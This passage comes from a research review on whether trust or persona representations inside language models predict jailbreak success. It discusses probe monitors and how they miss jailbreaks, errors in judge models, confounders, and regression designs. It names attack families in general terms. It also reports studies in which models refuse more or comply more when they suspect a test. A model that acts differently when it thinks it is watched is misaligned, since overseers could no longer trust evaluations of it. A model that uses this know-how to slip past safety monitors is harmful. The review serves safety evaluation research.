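Ball and colleagues found no clear link between how much a jailbreak lowered the harm signal and how often it worked. Asking for the answer as a poem lowered the signal more than most jailbreaks did, but it succeeded only 33% of the time on Vicuna 13B. One role-play attack lowered the signal much less and succeeded about 96% of the time on Qwen. The average reductions cover only successful attempts, so they can't be used to tell whether the signal separates successes from failures within one type of attack.

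### How both results can hold

Ball and colleagues compare requests with and without a jailbreak, while Kirch and colleagues compare successful jailbreaks with failed ones. A feature common to all jailbreaks could be a good target for a defence but useless for predicting which ones succeed.

Suppose an activation has three numbers and the model answers a harmful request when they add up to more than 3. A harmful request with no jailbreak gives (0, 0, 0). Every jailbreak raises the first number to 3, and the other two depend on the attack and the request.

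| Attempt | Activation | Sum | Outcome | Sum after subtracting (3, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A, request 1 | (3, 1, 0) | 4 | Answers | 1 |
| Attack A, request 2 | (3, −1, 0) | 2 | Refuses | −1 |
| Attack B, request 1 | (3, 0, 1) | 4 | Answers | 1 |
| Attack B, request 2 | (3, 0, −1) | 2 | Refuses | −1 |

The average jailbreak vector is (3, 0, 0) for both attacks, and subtracting it stops both. But a probe trained on attack A relies on the second number, which is always 0 under attack B, so the probe can't predict which B attempts will succeed. The first number can't help predict success under either attack because it is 3 in every attempt.

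Chua and colleagues' results in Llama-3.1-8B suggest one way a probe could do worse than guessing. Successful role-play attacks suppressed the refusal signal, but successful rewriting attacks did not. A probe trained on role-play might therefore learn that a strong refusal signal means an attack will fail, and misjudge the rewriting attacks that work. They also found that the internal signal that a request is harmful returns once the model starts writing, too late to change its response. A monitor could use that signal to interrupt a reply, but not to predict a jailbreak before the reply begins.

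Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, plotted activations from Llama-3.1-8B for seven families of jailbreak and several sets of harmless prompts. The jailbreak families occupied different regions, and some overlapped with harmless prompts, including ones that merely sound dangerous. Dang and colleagues caution that the plots do not settle whether a shared safety direction exists. The plots keep only the three directions of greatest variation out of 4,096 dimensions, so groups that overlap in them may be well separated in other directions.

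The same paper shows that an easy comparison can make a signal look more accurate than it is. Dang and colleagues measured how widely a model spreads its attention, and in nine models this measure separated harmful requests from school mathematics problems with a peak AUROC close to 1. But their defence for Llama-3.1-8B had to compare the signal with a baseline from each prompt. Without that baseline, the model refused 78% of harmless but sensitive prompts, up from 1.4%.

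### What a probe at the last token misses

Most of these probes read a single activation at the end of the prompt. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) tested what reading only that activation misses, using probes trained to tell plain harmful requests from harmless ones. Doda ran them on the same harmful requests placed in jailbreak templates and on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

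| Share of prompts flagged | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| Same requests in jailbreaks | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| Harmless look-alikes | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |

Lowering the threshold would catch more jailbreaks but flag even more harmless prompts. Using a larger probe did not reliably improve detection. Compressing each activation to 1,024 numbers instead of the original 64 raised detection to 78.0% in Llama but lowered it to 55.7% in OLMo3.

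The probes could pick up very little of what distinguished the missed jailbreaks from harmless prompts. They use a 64-dimensional subspace of the 4,096-dimensional activation space, and only 2.4 to 3.5% of the squared length of the direction from harmless prompts to missed jailbreaks lay in that subspace. For plain harmful requests, the figure was 9.0 to 12.6%. A random direction would average about 1.6%.

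Doda then ran the probes at earlier tokens. In the 279 missed jailbreaks where the original request could be found in the text, the probe always fired on that request. But the probe also fired somewhere in every harmless look-alike, which weakens this evidence. A filter that blocked any prompt with a high-scoring token would block all the harmless look-alikes too.

The order of the activations turned out to be more informative than the highest score. Doda fitted two statistical models of how activations change from token to token, one on plain harmful prompts and one on harmless prompts, and scored each new prompt by which model explained it better:

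$$s=\frac{1}{T}\Big[\log p_{\text{harmful}}(z_1,\dots,z_T)-\log p_{\text{harmless}}(z_1,\dots,z_T)\Big]$$

Here $z_1$ to $z_T$ are compressed activations for the *T* tokens of the user's message. This score flagged 97 to 98% of the jailbreaks and only 6 to 15% of the harmless look-alikes, although its training data contained no jailbreaks. It detects jailbreak prompts whether or not they work, so it does not yet predict success.

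A trust score read at the last token could have the same weakness, because a user's claims about themselves may come hundreds of tokens earlier. Ye and colleagues avoided this problem by averaging their role probes' scores over the planted command.

### Size, capability and results from other models

The simplest predictors of how easily a model is jailbroken require no access to its activations. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 59 models of 135 million to 5 billion parameters on 70 harmful questions, using 12 methods that included asking the question directly. Model size barely correlated with average attack success rate (rank correlation +0.11). The amount of training data and scores on a general knowledge test did correlate with attack success rate, but the relationship depended on the attack.

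| Predictor | Plain request | Optimised string | Template with an optimised ending | Gradual approach over several turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of training data | −0.49 | −0.52 | +0.15 | +0.14 |
| General knowledge score | −0.71 | −0.60 | +0.55 | +0.54 |

More knowledgeable models were better at refusing plain harmful requests but more vulnerable to elaborate attacks. Wang and colleagues suggest that weak models lose track of a complicated prompt and give irrelevant replies, which count as safe. In support of this, the model families that best resisted complex attacks also gave the least relevant replies. But the 59 models come from only 15 families, so these correlations rest on fewer than 59 independent cases.

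Training methods also mattered. MiniCPM-2B answered 18.6% of plain harmful requests after supervised fine-tuning and 45.7% after subsequent direct preference optimization. Wang and colleagues suspect that the preference data favored helpful answers and included too few examples of refusal.

When another language model writes the attacks, the attacker's capability also matters. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs and used the capability gap between attacker and target to predict the attack success rate. The rate fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker.

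Comparisons of only a few models can easily miss such patterns. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.64 between model size and ASR across seven models, which was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.12). With seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 in either direction to be significant at the 0.05 level. A study relating trust scores to ASR in a handful of models would face the same limit.

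Results from one model also help to predict which prompts will work on another. Chang and colleagues took the 10% of their jailbreak prompts that worked best on one model and tried them on others. Models from a different pretraining run on the same data answered these prompts 93% as often as the original model, and models pretrained on different data answered them 92% as often. However, the best attack template for one model was also the best for the other in only 27% of pairs of models from different pretraining runs. These models all had the same architecture and safety training, so results would probably carry over less well between unrelated models.

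### Scores that compare models directly

*N-GLARE* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) computes an activation-based score that can be compared across models. It first maps the range of a model's activations on harmless prompts and rescales the activations by their normal variation, which removes differences in units. It then tracks how the activations move during a conversation and measures the angle at which they leave that range. The score is larger when these angles differ more between jailbreaks and harmless conversations.

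Lin and colleagues report that, across more than 40 models and 20 attack strategies, rankings by this score closely matched rankings from actual attacks, at less than 1% of the cost. In Qwen3-4B, the score distinguished a version with extra safety training from the base version and from one whose safety training had been undone. These versions differ greatly, so ranking only models with ordinary safety training would be a harder test. A signal inside the model can therefore help predict which models are easier to jailbreak, but this signal does not represent trust or persona.

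Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, use only what models write. They collected replies from 82 models by 24 providers and converted each reply into a vector with a separate text-embedding model. The distance between models *i* and *j* is

$$D_{ij}=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\,\lVert \mu_i-\mu_j\rVert$$

where *m* is the number of prompts and $\mu_i$ holds model *i*'s average reply vector for each prompt. The researchers placed the models on an eight-dimensional map that roughly preserves these distances. To predict a new model's ASR, they combined an estimate from the map with the share of attacks that succeeded in the small sample:

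$$\hat y=\alpha\,\hat y_{\text{sample}}+(1-\alpha)\,\hat y_{\text{map}}$$

The map is useful because small samples are noisy. If a model's true attack success rate is 40%, an estimate from five prompts has a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points. The average weight given to the sample estimate, α, rose from 17% with one prompt to 84% with 50.

Helm and colleagues tested this on the 79 models with complete replies. They repeatedly used 50 models to build the predictor and 29 to test it, and measured each model's true attack success rate (ASR) on 2,622 prompts. With five prompts, the combination beat both the average ASR of all models and the average for the same provider. Adding a Rasch model, a standard method that accounts for some prompts being harder to refuse than others, reduced the average error to 10.8 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for the Rasch model alone. With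 50 prompts, the map improved on the plain sample by only 0.3 points.

The method was also good at finding the most vulnerable quarter of models. Helm and colleagues measured this by the area under the precision-recall curve, which would be about 0.25 for random guessing. The area was 0.84 with 10 prompts and 0.94 with 50.

A map built from replies to harmless prompts was about as useful as one built from replies to a typical category of harmful prompts. The map may therefore reflect general response patterns that related models share. Because the researchers split the models at random, the 50 used for training could include models closely related to a test model. Holding out all of a provider's models would show how well the method works on an unfamiliar kind of model.

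Helm and colleagues also tested how vulnerability varies with context by giving Gemma-3-4B 100 different system prompts. Its ASR ranged from 22 to 80%. The area under the precision-recall curve for finding the most vulnerable quarter of system prompts was 0.62 with five test prompts, 0.73 with ten and 0.86 with 50. Researchers could measure a persona score under the same 100 system prompts and compare it with these results. A score that did no better than ten test prompts could still save some computation, but it would add little to what developers can already learn by testing the model.

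## Errors that can create or hide a correlation

Random errors in measuring either the trust or persona score or the attack success rate (ASR) usually weaken the correlation between them. Errors that vary with the score can create a correlation where there is none, for example if a judge model makes more mistakes on replies written in a certain persona.

### Mistakes by the judge

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how a judge's mistakes affect the measured rate. If a model's true success rate is α, the expected measurement is

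$$E[\mathrm{ASR}]=\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

Here TPR is the share of harmful responses that the judge flags, and FPR is the share of harmless responses that it wrongly flags. In their example, two models both answer half of all harmful requests, and the judge is 80% accurate on each model, but the measured ASR is 46% for one and 60% for the other. The table shows the error rates these figures imply and the results of two possible corrections.

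| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Harmful answers caught (TPR) | 76% | 90% |
| Harmless replies wrongly flagged (FPR) | 16% | 30% |
| Measured ASR | 46% | 60% |
| Measured ASR multiplied by precision | 38% | 45% |
| Measured ASR corrected for both errors | 50% | 50% |

Precision is the share of flagged replies that really are harmful. Multiplying by it removes the wrongly flagged replies but does not restore the harmful ones the judge missed, so the models still seem to differ. Correcting for both errors means solving the first equation for α:

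$$\alpha=\frac{\mathrm{ASR}-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}$$

Judge errors could make trust look predictive when it isn't. Steering Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct towards trust sometimes made it switch to a safe related topic instead of refusing. If a judge counts these evasive replies as successes more often than plain refusals, the measured attack success rate will rise with trust even if the model doesn't give more harmful help. Judge errors could also hide a real correlation. If a persona's jokes or slang make harmful answers harder to recognise, the judge will miss some of them and the measured rate will be too low.

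Judges can be very inaccurate on difficult replies. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) ran five kinds of attack on four open models of 1 to 32 billion parameters and had people label 6,642 replies that a first judge had flagged as harmful. The labellers considered only 1,437 (22%) harmful, although they counted any attempt to comply, even a factually wrong one. Four other judges did little better than chance on a balanced selection of these replies. One judge's AUROC on replies from Llama-3.1-8B ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the attack. Using several judges did not solve the problem, because on some requests almost all of them made the same mistake.

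These figures overstate how badly judges do in an ordinary evaluation, because the researchers included only replies that the first judge had flagged. This left out most of the plain refusals that any judge can recognise. Park and colleagues checked their own judge, GPT-4, on 100 replies that were not selected this way. It agreed with the majority of three expert annotators 92% of the time, wrongly flagging 4.8% of harmless replies and missing 13.2% of harmful ones. A search for stock refusal phrases agreed with the annotators only 62% of the time. It also missed 13.2% of harmful replies, but it wrongly flagged 53.2% of harmless ones.

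If a judge's error rates are the same in every context, the measured difference in ASR between two contexts is the true difference multiplied by TPR − FPR. A true difference of 50 percentage points would appear as about 41 points with the GPT-4 judge and 17 with the phrase search.

But error rates vary. The phrase search gave Llama-2-7B an ASR of 0% on two other collections of requests, which could not happen if it always flagged half of all harmless replies. It detects stock refusals well but counts evasive or irrelevant replies as successes, so its error rate depends on how a model avoids helping, which a persona can change. Researchers can correct for this by having people label random samples of flagged and unflagged replies at low, middle and high values of the trust or persona score, then adjusting the ASR separately at each level.

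### Unequal attempts, requests and attacks

A model with a small chance of giving a harmful answer will probably give one eventually if an attacker keeps trying. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a comparison by Huang and colleagues of two attacks on Llama-2-13B, with reported success rates of 89% and 31%. The first attack had 392 replies per request to choose from, and the second had one. If each reply has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful reply in 392 is

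$$1-0.99^{392}\approx 0.98$$

A judge that wrongly flags 1% of replies would likewise report success on 98% of requests, even if the model never gave harmful help.

Chouldechova and colleagues also tested how often repeated sampling alone would succeed. They sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to Llama-2-7B without a jailbreak and sampled 50 replies to each, with highly random word choice. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same model, though with a slightly different judge.

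Giving every context the same number of attempts doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose a model always answers 20% of requests and never answers the rest in one context, but answers every request 20% of the time in another. With one reply per request, the ASR is 20% in both. If the best of ten replies counts, it is 20% in the first context and 89% in the second. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a similar effect in Llama 2, where more random word choice mostly left the success rate of single replies near 20% but raised the rate for the best of 49. An imaginative persona could also raise the best-of-many rate by making replies more varied. Researchers can avoid this by reporting the average success rate per reply.

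The requests may not be harmful. The set of 160 included a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten of the set's requests about political activities and found only one that would clearly violate OpenAI's policy if a model complied. A trust score might predict whether a model answers borderline questions like these but not whether it gives dangerous help. Researchers should therefore screen the requests and analyse borderline ones separately.

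Tuning an attack to one context also inflates its attack success rate (ASR) in that context. Researchers usually tune attacks against a model's default state, which makes other personas look safer than they are. Distance from the default persona would then seem to protect the model, which could hide that persona drift actually makes it more vulnerable.

Park and colleagues tested for this by re-optimising the attack string with each personality description in place. The ASR changed by up to 12 percentage points in Llama-2-7B and by at most 4 in the other six models. The largest change was a fall, from 54% to 42% for the neurotic personality, so tuning the attack to the persona did not make it stronger. But the search found exactly the same string for about 80% of requests, so this was a weak test of what a well-adapted attack could do. A stronger test would optimise the attack separately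 in each context, with an equal budget, until the strings differed.

### Success rates near 0 or 100%

A score cannot correlate with an attack success rate (ASR) that never changes. Under the genetic attack, Llama-3-8B had an ASR of 0% in all six states that Park and colleagues tested. Only two of their 21 combinations of model and attack had a default ASR between 20 and 80%, so in the other 19 the ASR had little room to fall or little room to rise.

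Extreme success rates can also create a misleading correlation. Park and colleagues measure how stable a model's attack success rate is across states by subtracting twice its standard deviation from 1. Llama-3-8B scores 1 under the genetic attack because the attack never succeeds, while Vicuna-7B scores 0.977 under the optimised-string attack because the attack almost always succeeds. A persona score could therefore correlate with stability only because it identifies models with extreme average success rates. To avoid this, researchers can adjust the strength of the attack until about half the attempts succeed. They can also sample many replies to each prompt and use the share that are harmful.

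When successful jailbreaks are rare, a probe's accuracy can make it look more useful than it is. Kirch and colleagues tested their probes on data in which half of the attempts had succeeded, but the median attack on Llama-3.2-3B succeeded only 2% of the time. At that rate, 1,000 attempts would include 20 successes and 980 failures. A probe that correctly classifies 80% of each would flag 16 successes and 196 failures, so fewer than 8% of its warnings would be right. Balanced data are fine for measuring AUROC, but researchers should report precision at the success rate expected in use.

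### Models that recognise a test

A model may respond differently to a harmful request if it treats the request as a test. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, studied this in Qwen3-32B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. They drew 500 responses to each of 55 harmful requests, chosen because they often led the model to mention being tested. Qwen refused 34.7% of the time when its reasoning did not mention a test, 42.6% when it mentioned a test of its abilities, such as following instructions, and 79.8% when it mentioned a test of its safety.

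Recognising a test can also make a model more compliant. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes cases where a model carried out a harmful task because it treated the situation as hypothetical. In some examples, steering the model towards test awareness turned a refusal into compliance.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested can be a confounder that biases results in either direction. An implausible cover story might lower the model's trust score and also make it suspect a safety test, leading it to refuse. Low trust would then correlate with refusal without contributing to it. If the model instead suspected a test of its abilities, it might comply despite the low trust score, which would weaken a real correlation between trust and compliance.

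The problem also affects comparisons between models. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of OLMo 3 32B from successive stages of training. The version trained with reinforcement learning mentioned tests much more often than the two earlier versions.

Suppressing a model's recognition that it is being tested is an imperfect control because the intervention can affect refusals in other ways. Feng and colleagues identified neurons in QwQ-32B whose activity changed when the model's reasoning mentioned a test, and held them at their average level for the rest of the reasoning. Mentions of tests almost disappeared, but the model also refused less often. Even on questions where it had not mentioned a test before the intervention, holding 30,000 of these neurons constant cut the refusal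 rate from 56.5% to 46.4%. Holding randomly chosen neurons constant cut it only to 54.5%.

Feng and colleagues estimate that the missing mentions explain only 4 to 10% of the fall in refusals. About half of the fall came from the neurons' direct contribution to the refusal direction. Using this method to remove test recognition from a trust experiment would therefore also weaken refusal.

A safer approach is to use realistic requests, record whether the model mentions a test, and check whether the correlation holds among responses that don't mention one. This check is imperfect because the mention may result from how the model has already interpreted the prompt. When Zhuang and Aranguri cut off Qwen's reasoning just before a mention and let the model continue, it produced the same kind of mention again 66% of the time. They also inserted mentions into reasoning that had none, but the paper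 describes the direction of the effect inconsistently, so this experiment does not settle whether the mention itself changes the answer.

### Scores that already contain the outcome

Measuring a score during the reply, as Su and colleagues did in Qwen2.5-14B, makes it look more predictive than it is. For example, a model's projection onto a persona vector for malice might average 2 at the end of the prompt, whether or not the jailbreak is about to succeed. Writing a harmful answer might then move it to 6, and writing a refusal to 1. The projection would separate successes from failures almost perfectly during the reply, even though it did no better than chance beforehand.

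For models that reason in writing, the measurement must come before the reasoning, because whether the model refuses may be settled long before the reply begins. Calculating the AUROC at each token would reveal the problem, since a sharp rise at the first words of the reply would suggest that the score mostly reflects what the model is already doing.

A score can also reflect the outcome because of its training data, for example when the assistant in the training conversations helps only trustworthy users. Measuring the score before the reply does not fix this error.

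### Wording, length and topic

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) show in *False Sense of Security* that a probe can easily learn wording instead of meaning. They trained probes on Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The probes were at least 98% accurate on held-out requests from the same collections, but a classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well, mostly scoring above 95%. Probes trained on one harmful collection recognised between 0 and 43% of the requests in two harmful collections they had not been trained on.

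Some of that drop could come from a badly placed threshold, but a second experiment suggests that the probes were responding to wording. The researchers took requests from a collection called AdvBench and had GPT-4o replace the harmful content with something harmless while keeping the grammar and length. For example, a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. GPT-4o then rephrased the harmless versions. The table shows how often the probes wrongly flagged these harmless requests.

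| Model | Harmless content, original phrasing | Harmless content, rephrased |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 75.6% | 17.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.4% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 73.6% | 0.2% |

The probes had largely learned how harmful requests are phrased. They also wrongly flagged 40 to 80% of harmless questions, such as how to kill a computer process, that contained alarming words. Probes on the first layer, where the model has done very little processing, reached 94 to 98% accuracy on familiar collections but failed on unfamiliar ones in the same way as probes on later layers.

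The probes had an easier way to separate their training examples than by harmfulness, so these failures don't show that the models lack a concept of harm. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether requests were harmful, the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time.

A trust vector may similarly measure politeness if the trustworthy users in its training data are polite and the untrustworthy ones are rude. It would then predict jailbreaks in a test set where polite attacks happen to work better, and fail to detect a real effect of trust in a set where every attacker is polite. Researchers can test for this by changing only the facts that bear on trust, then only the wording, and comparing how much the vector's score changes. They should also check that the score predicts jailbreaks better than a classifier given only the text.

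Prompt length is another possible confounder. A persona description makes the prompt longer, so comparing it with an empty system prompt doesn't separate the effect of the persona from the effect of the added text. Park and colleagues chose shared role prompts of 50 to 136 words to roughly match the length of their personality descriptions (47 to 105 words), but the default state had no description. A neutral description of similar length would be a better baseline.

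The success of an attack can depend heavily on the topic of the request. Park and colleagues sorted 520 harmful requests by category and tried the optimised-string attack on Llama-2-7B in all six states. The attack failed in every state for 12% of requests about malicious software, compared with 60% of those about endangering children and 67% of those about terrorism. The last two categories had only 10 and 12 requests, but the gap is large. If people asking about software tend to sound like professionals, they might get high trust scores because of how they sound and more harmful answers because of the topic. Using the same requests in every context removes this error, as does comparing scores only within a category.

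### Pooling different attack families

Suppose a researcher collects equal numbers of attempts from two attack families. Role-play attempts have a mean trust score of 1 and succeed 20% of the time. Rewritten requests have a mean trust score of 3 and succeed 80% of the time. Within each family, the trust score has a standard deviation of 0.5 and no relation to success.

When the researcher combines the data, the overall means are 2 for trust and 0.5 for success. Each family lies 1 away from the first mean and 0.3 away from the second, so the correlation across all attempts is

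$$r=\frac{1\times 0.3}{\sqrt{1^2+0.5^2}\times 0.5}\approx 0.54$$

If the scores are normally distributed, the pooled AUROC is about 0.80, even though it is 0.5 within each family. A correlation calculated from the two families' averages would be exactly 1.

Pooling can also hide a real relationship. In the next example, each additional point of trust raises the success rate by 20 percentage points within both families.

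| Attack family | Trust score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 1 | 50% |
| Role-play | 2 | 70% |
| Rewritten request | 3 | 40% |
| Rewritten request | 4 | 60% |

With the same number of attempts in each row, the pooled correlation is exactly 0 because the family with higher trust scores is less effective overall.

Pooling responses to different requests can also distort a correlation. In Zhuang and Aranguri's pooled data, Qwen refused 37 percentage points more often when it suspected a safety test than when it suspected a test of its abilities. The difference fell to 32 points when responses to the same request were compared, so about 5 points came from differences between requests.

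The simplest control is to calculate the AUROC separately for each family and then average the results. A logistic regression can do much the same by giving each family *f* its own starting level:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{success})}{1-P(\text{success})}=a_f+b\,s$$

Here *s* is the trust score, and *b* measures its relationship to success within families. In the first example *b* would be close to 0, and in the second it would be positive.

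### Repeated requests and searches over settings

A probe can also learn which requests tend to succeed. Kirch and colleagues used every request in 35 attacks, then randomly assigned 80% of the attempts to training and 20% to testing. Even if balancing the data left only five attempts per request, the request in a test attempt would have a 99.8% chance of also appearing in the training data. The probe could then do well by recognising an easy request. Putting all attempts that use the same request in the same set prevents this.

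Their test on unfamiliar attacks still overlaps with the training data, which contains the same requests under other attacks. This overlap makes the poor results more convincing, because the probes performed badly on a new attack even when they could have been trained on the same requests.

Park and colleagues' probe has the same weakness. They divided their examples by outcome, not by request, so nearly every test example shared its request with a training example. This overlap could inflate the AUROC of about 0.97, but it cannot explain the correlation between each state's average projection and its ASR. Every state had the same 50 requests, so the requests' effects cancel out when the averages are compared.

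Trying many layers creates another opportunity for error. With six contexts, a correlation has to reach about 0.81 in either direction to be significant at the 0.05 level. Llama-2-13B has 40 layers. If a researcher tested a useless score at 40 independent layers, the chance of at least one significant result would be

$$1-0.95^{40}\approx 0.87$$

Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the real chance of a false positive is lower than it would be if the layers were independent, but still well above 5%. Park and colleagues report correlations from 0.95 to 0.98 at an early, a middle and a late layer, so their result does not seem to depend on the choice of layer. The *p*-values for these correlations match five data points, not six, so the calculation apparently left out the default state.

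Searching over steering strengths can bias comparisons between methods. Kirch and colleagues tried five strengths in each direction for their linear probes but 24 combinations of settings for the nonlinear ones, which gave the nonlinear probes more chances of a good result. They chose the settings that least reduced general knowledge scores, which biases the comparison less than choosing the ones with the largest effect on jailbreaks. Researchers should choose the layer and strength on one set of requests and attacks, report results on another, and apply the same search to the random directions they use as a baseline.

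### Correlations from a few contexts

A high correlation based on a few contexts is very uncertain. The usual way to calculate a confidence interval is to transform the correlation *r* into a number whose errors are roughly normal:

$$z=\frac12\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r},\qquad \mathrm{SE}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

Here *n* is the number of contexts and SE is the standard error of *z*. A 95% interval for *z* is *z* ± 1.96 SE, and converting its endpoints back gives a 95% interval for *r*.

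| | Six training states | Fifteen shared role prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation *r* | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| Transformed value *z* | 1.74 | 0.71 |
| Standard error | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| 95% interval for *z* | 0.61 to 2.87 | 0.14 to 1.27 |
| 95% interval for *r* | 0.54 to 0.99 | 0.14 to 0.86 |

Park and colleagues found these two correlations in Llama-2-13B, between the average projection onto their axis and the ASR. On the new role prompts, the axis could account for anywhere from 2% to 74% of the variation in ASR between contexts. The two intervals also overlap so much that the fall from 0.94 to 0.61 could be due to chance. The interval for the six states is probably too narrow, because the calculation doesn't account for the axis having been trained on outcomes from those same states.

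Errors in each context's ASR can also make a correlation look weaker than it is. With 50 requests and a true rate of 50%, an ASR has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. If the true rates vary between contexts with a standard deviation of 5 points, most of the measured variation would be noise, and a true correlation of 0.8 would appear on average as about 0.46. Using the same requests in every context removes some of this noise, and more requests or more replies per request would reduce it further.

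Testing more requests cannot make up for having too few contexts. Helm and colleagues tried 100 system prompts on Gemma-3-4B. With that many contexts, a correlation of 0.61 would have a confidence interval of about 0.47 to 0.72. This calculation assumes independent contexts, so ten paraphrases of the same personality description do not count as ten contexts.

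## What evidence would support or refute the link

A convincing study would build its trust and persona directions before running any attack and measure them before the model replies. It would then test whether they improve predictions for attack families and models not used in the analysis. It would also need an intervention, because a signal can predict jailbreaks without affecting what the model does.

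### Fixing the directions before the attacks

To avoid finding a correlation by luck, researchers should publish the vectors, the layer and the expected sign of the effect before they run the first attack.

Researchers could choose a layer for the trust vector by checking how well its score there separates honest from deceptive users who ask the same harmless question, using wording that differs from the examples used to build the vector. If a vector fails this check, it does not measure trust, so its failure to predict jailbreaks would not be evidence about whether trust predicts them.

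The main score would be the projection at the last token of the prompt. Lu and colleagues built the Assistant Axis from activations averaged over replies, so researchers would have to rebuild it from activations at the end of the prompt or show that the published version works there. A second score, averaged over the whole user message, would help detect claims that the main score might miss because they come much earlier.

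*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a Google DeepMind paper on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks, uses separate prompts to train its probes, choose their thresholds and test them. It includes existing jailbreaks and automated attacks only in the test set. A study of trust would need to separate requests, attack families and models in the same way.

### A design for each version

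To test whether these representations predict which prompts jailbreak a given model, researchers would keep the model fixed and try every request with every attack, at a strength where about half of the attempts succeed. They would sample 20 replies to each prompt. The results would support the link if a score based on the representations ranks successful attempts above failed ones within an attack family that was left out of the data used to fit the score.

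To test the context version, researchers would run the same attacks under 100 or more independently written system prompts. In Lu and colleagues' conversations, a model's position on the Assistant Axis depended mainly on the latest user message, so a score from an earlier turn may be out of date by the time of the attack. Researchers should therefore measure the score twice, once after a harmless first turn, when it could still give advance warning, and again at the end of the attack prompt.

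The system prompts must not hint at a test. Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, tested four open models of 24 to 72 billion parameters in English and five Indian languages. Telling the models that the conversation was a safety evaluation raised refusals of harmful requests by 13.8 percentage points on average. Even a note that an AI safety team would review the logs raised them by 7.1 points.

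To test the link across models, researchers need a measure they can compare between models. They could measure how far a fixed set of attacks moves a model's trust score, then divide by the score's standard deviation across ordinary users of that model. They would use this ratio to predict the attack success rate (ASR) of models from developers left out of the data used to fit the predictor. The ratio is useful only if it improves on predictions from the model's size, its developer and its replies to a few test prompts.

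### A regression with every predictor

One regression can cover all three versions. For request *i*, attack *a* and model *m*,

$$\log\frac{P(\text{success})}{1-P(\text{success})}=\beta_0+u_i+v_a+w_m+q_{am}+\beta_R R+\beta_H H+(\beta_S+b_m)\,S$$

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\beta_0$ | Log odds of success for a typical attempt |
| $u_i$ | How readily models answer request *i* |
| $v_a$ | How effective attack *a* is in general |
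| $w_m$ | How vulnerable model *m* is in general |
| $q_{am}$ | How much better or worse attack *a* works on model *m* than the other terms imply |
| $\beta_R R$ | Contribution of the refusal projection just before the reply |
| $\beta_H H$ | Contribution of the harm projection at the end of the request |
| $\beta_S S$ | Average contribution of the trust or persona score |
| $b_m S$ | How far the score's contribution in model *m* departs from that average |

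The regression is called mixed-effects because it combines fixed and random effects. The β coefficients are fixed effects, single numbers that apply throughout the data. The terms *u*, *v*, *w*, *q* and *b* are random effects. The regression treats each as a draw from a normal distribution and estimates that distribution's spread. This pulls estimates based on little data towards the average.

Researchers should use random effects where they want to generalise beyond the cases they tested. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends random effects for test items and prompt wordings but fixed effects for models, because researchers usually choose models deliberately and don't want to generalise to others. In this study, models should also be random effects, because the goal is to predict how easily untested models can be jailbroken.

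*DEPART* (2026), which compares models across languages, also lets the effect of a key predictor vary by model. It leaves out the three-way interaction between model, benchmark and language because that interaction can't be distinguished from noise with only one observation per combination. A jailbreak study with one reply per prompt would have the same problem, but 20 replies per prompt would allow a separate term for each combination of request, attack and model.

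Errors in this structure can change the conclusions. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) applies a similar regression to six models and finds that using this regression can change which claims about their ranking are credible. The paper also describes a first attempt that went wrong because it misspecified the random effects.

The equation as it stands has a single average coefficient for *S*, which would blend the three versions of the question. Splitting the score separates them:

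$$S=\bar S_m+(\bar S_{mc}-\bar S_m)+(S-\bar S_{mc})$$

Here $\bar S_m$ is the average score for model *m*, and $\bar S_{mc}$ is its average in context *c*. Suppose a model averages 1.0 overall and 1.5 when playing a pirate, and one attempt in the pirate context scores 1.8. The three parts are then 1.0, 0.5 and 0.3. If each part has its own coefficient, the first coefficient tests the model version, the second tests the context version and the third tests the prompt version. The regression would then also need a random effect for each context.

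### Testing the gain in prediction

Researchers would fit the regression with and without *S* on the training data, then compare the two on new data. One suitable measure is the average gain in the log probability of what actually happened:

$$G=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big[\log p_{\text{with }S}(y_n)-\log p_{\text{without }S}(y_n)\big]$$

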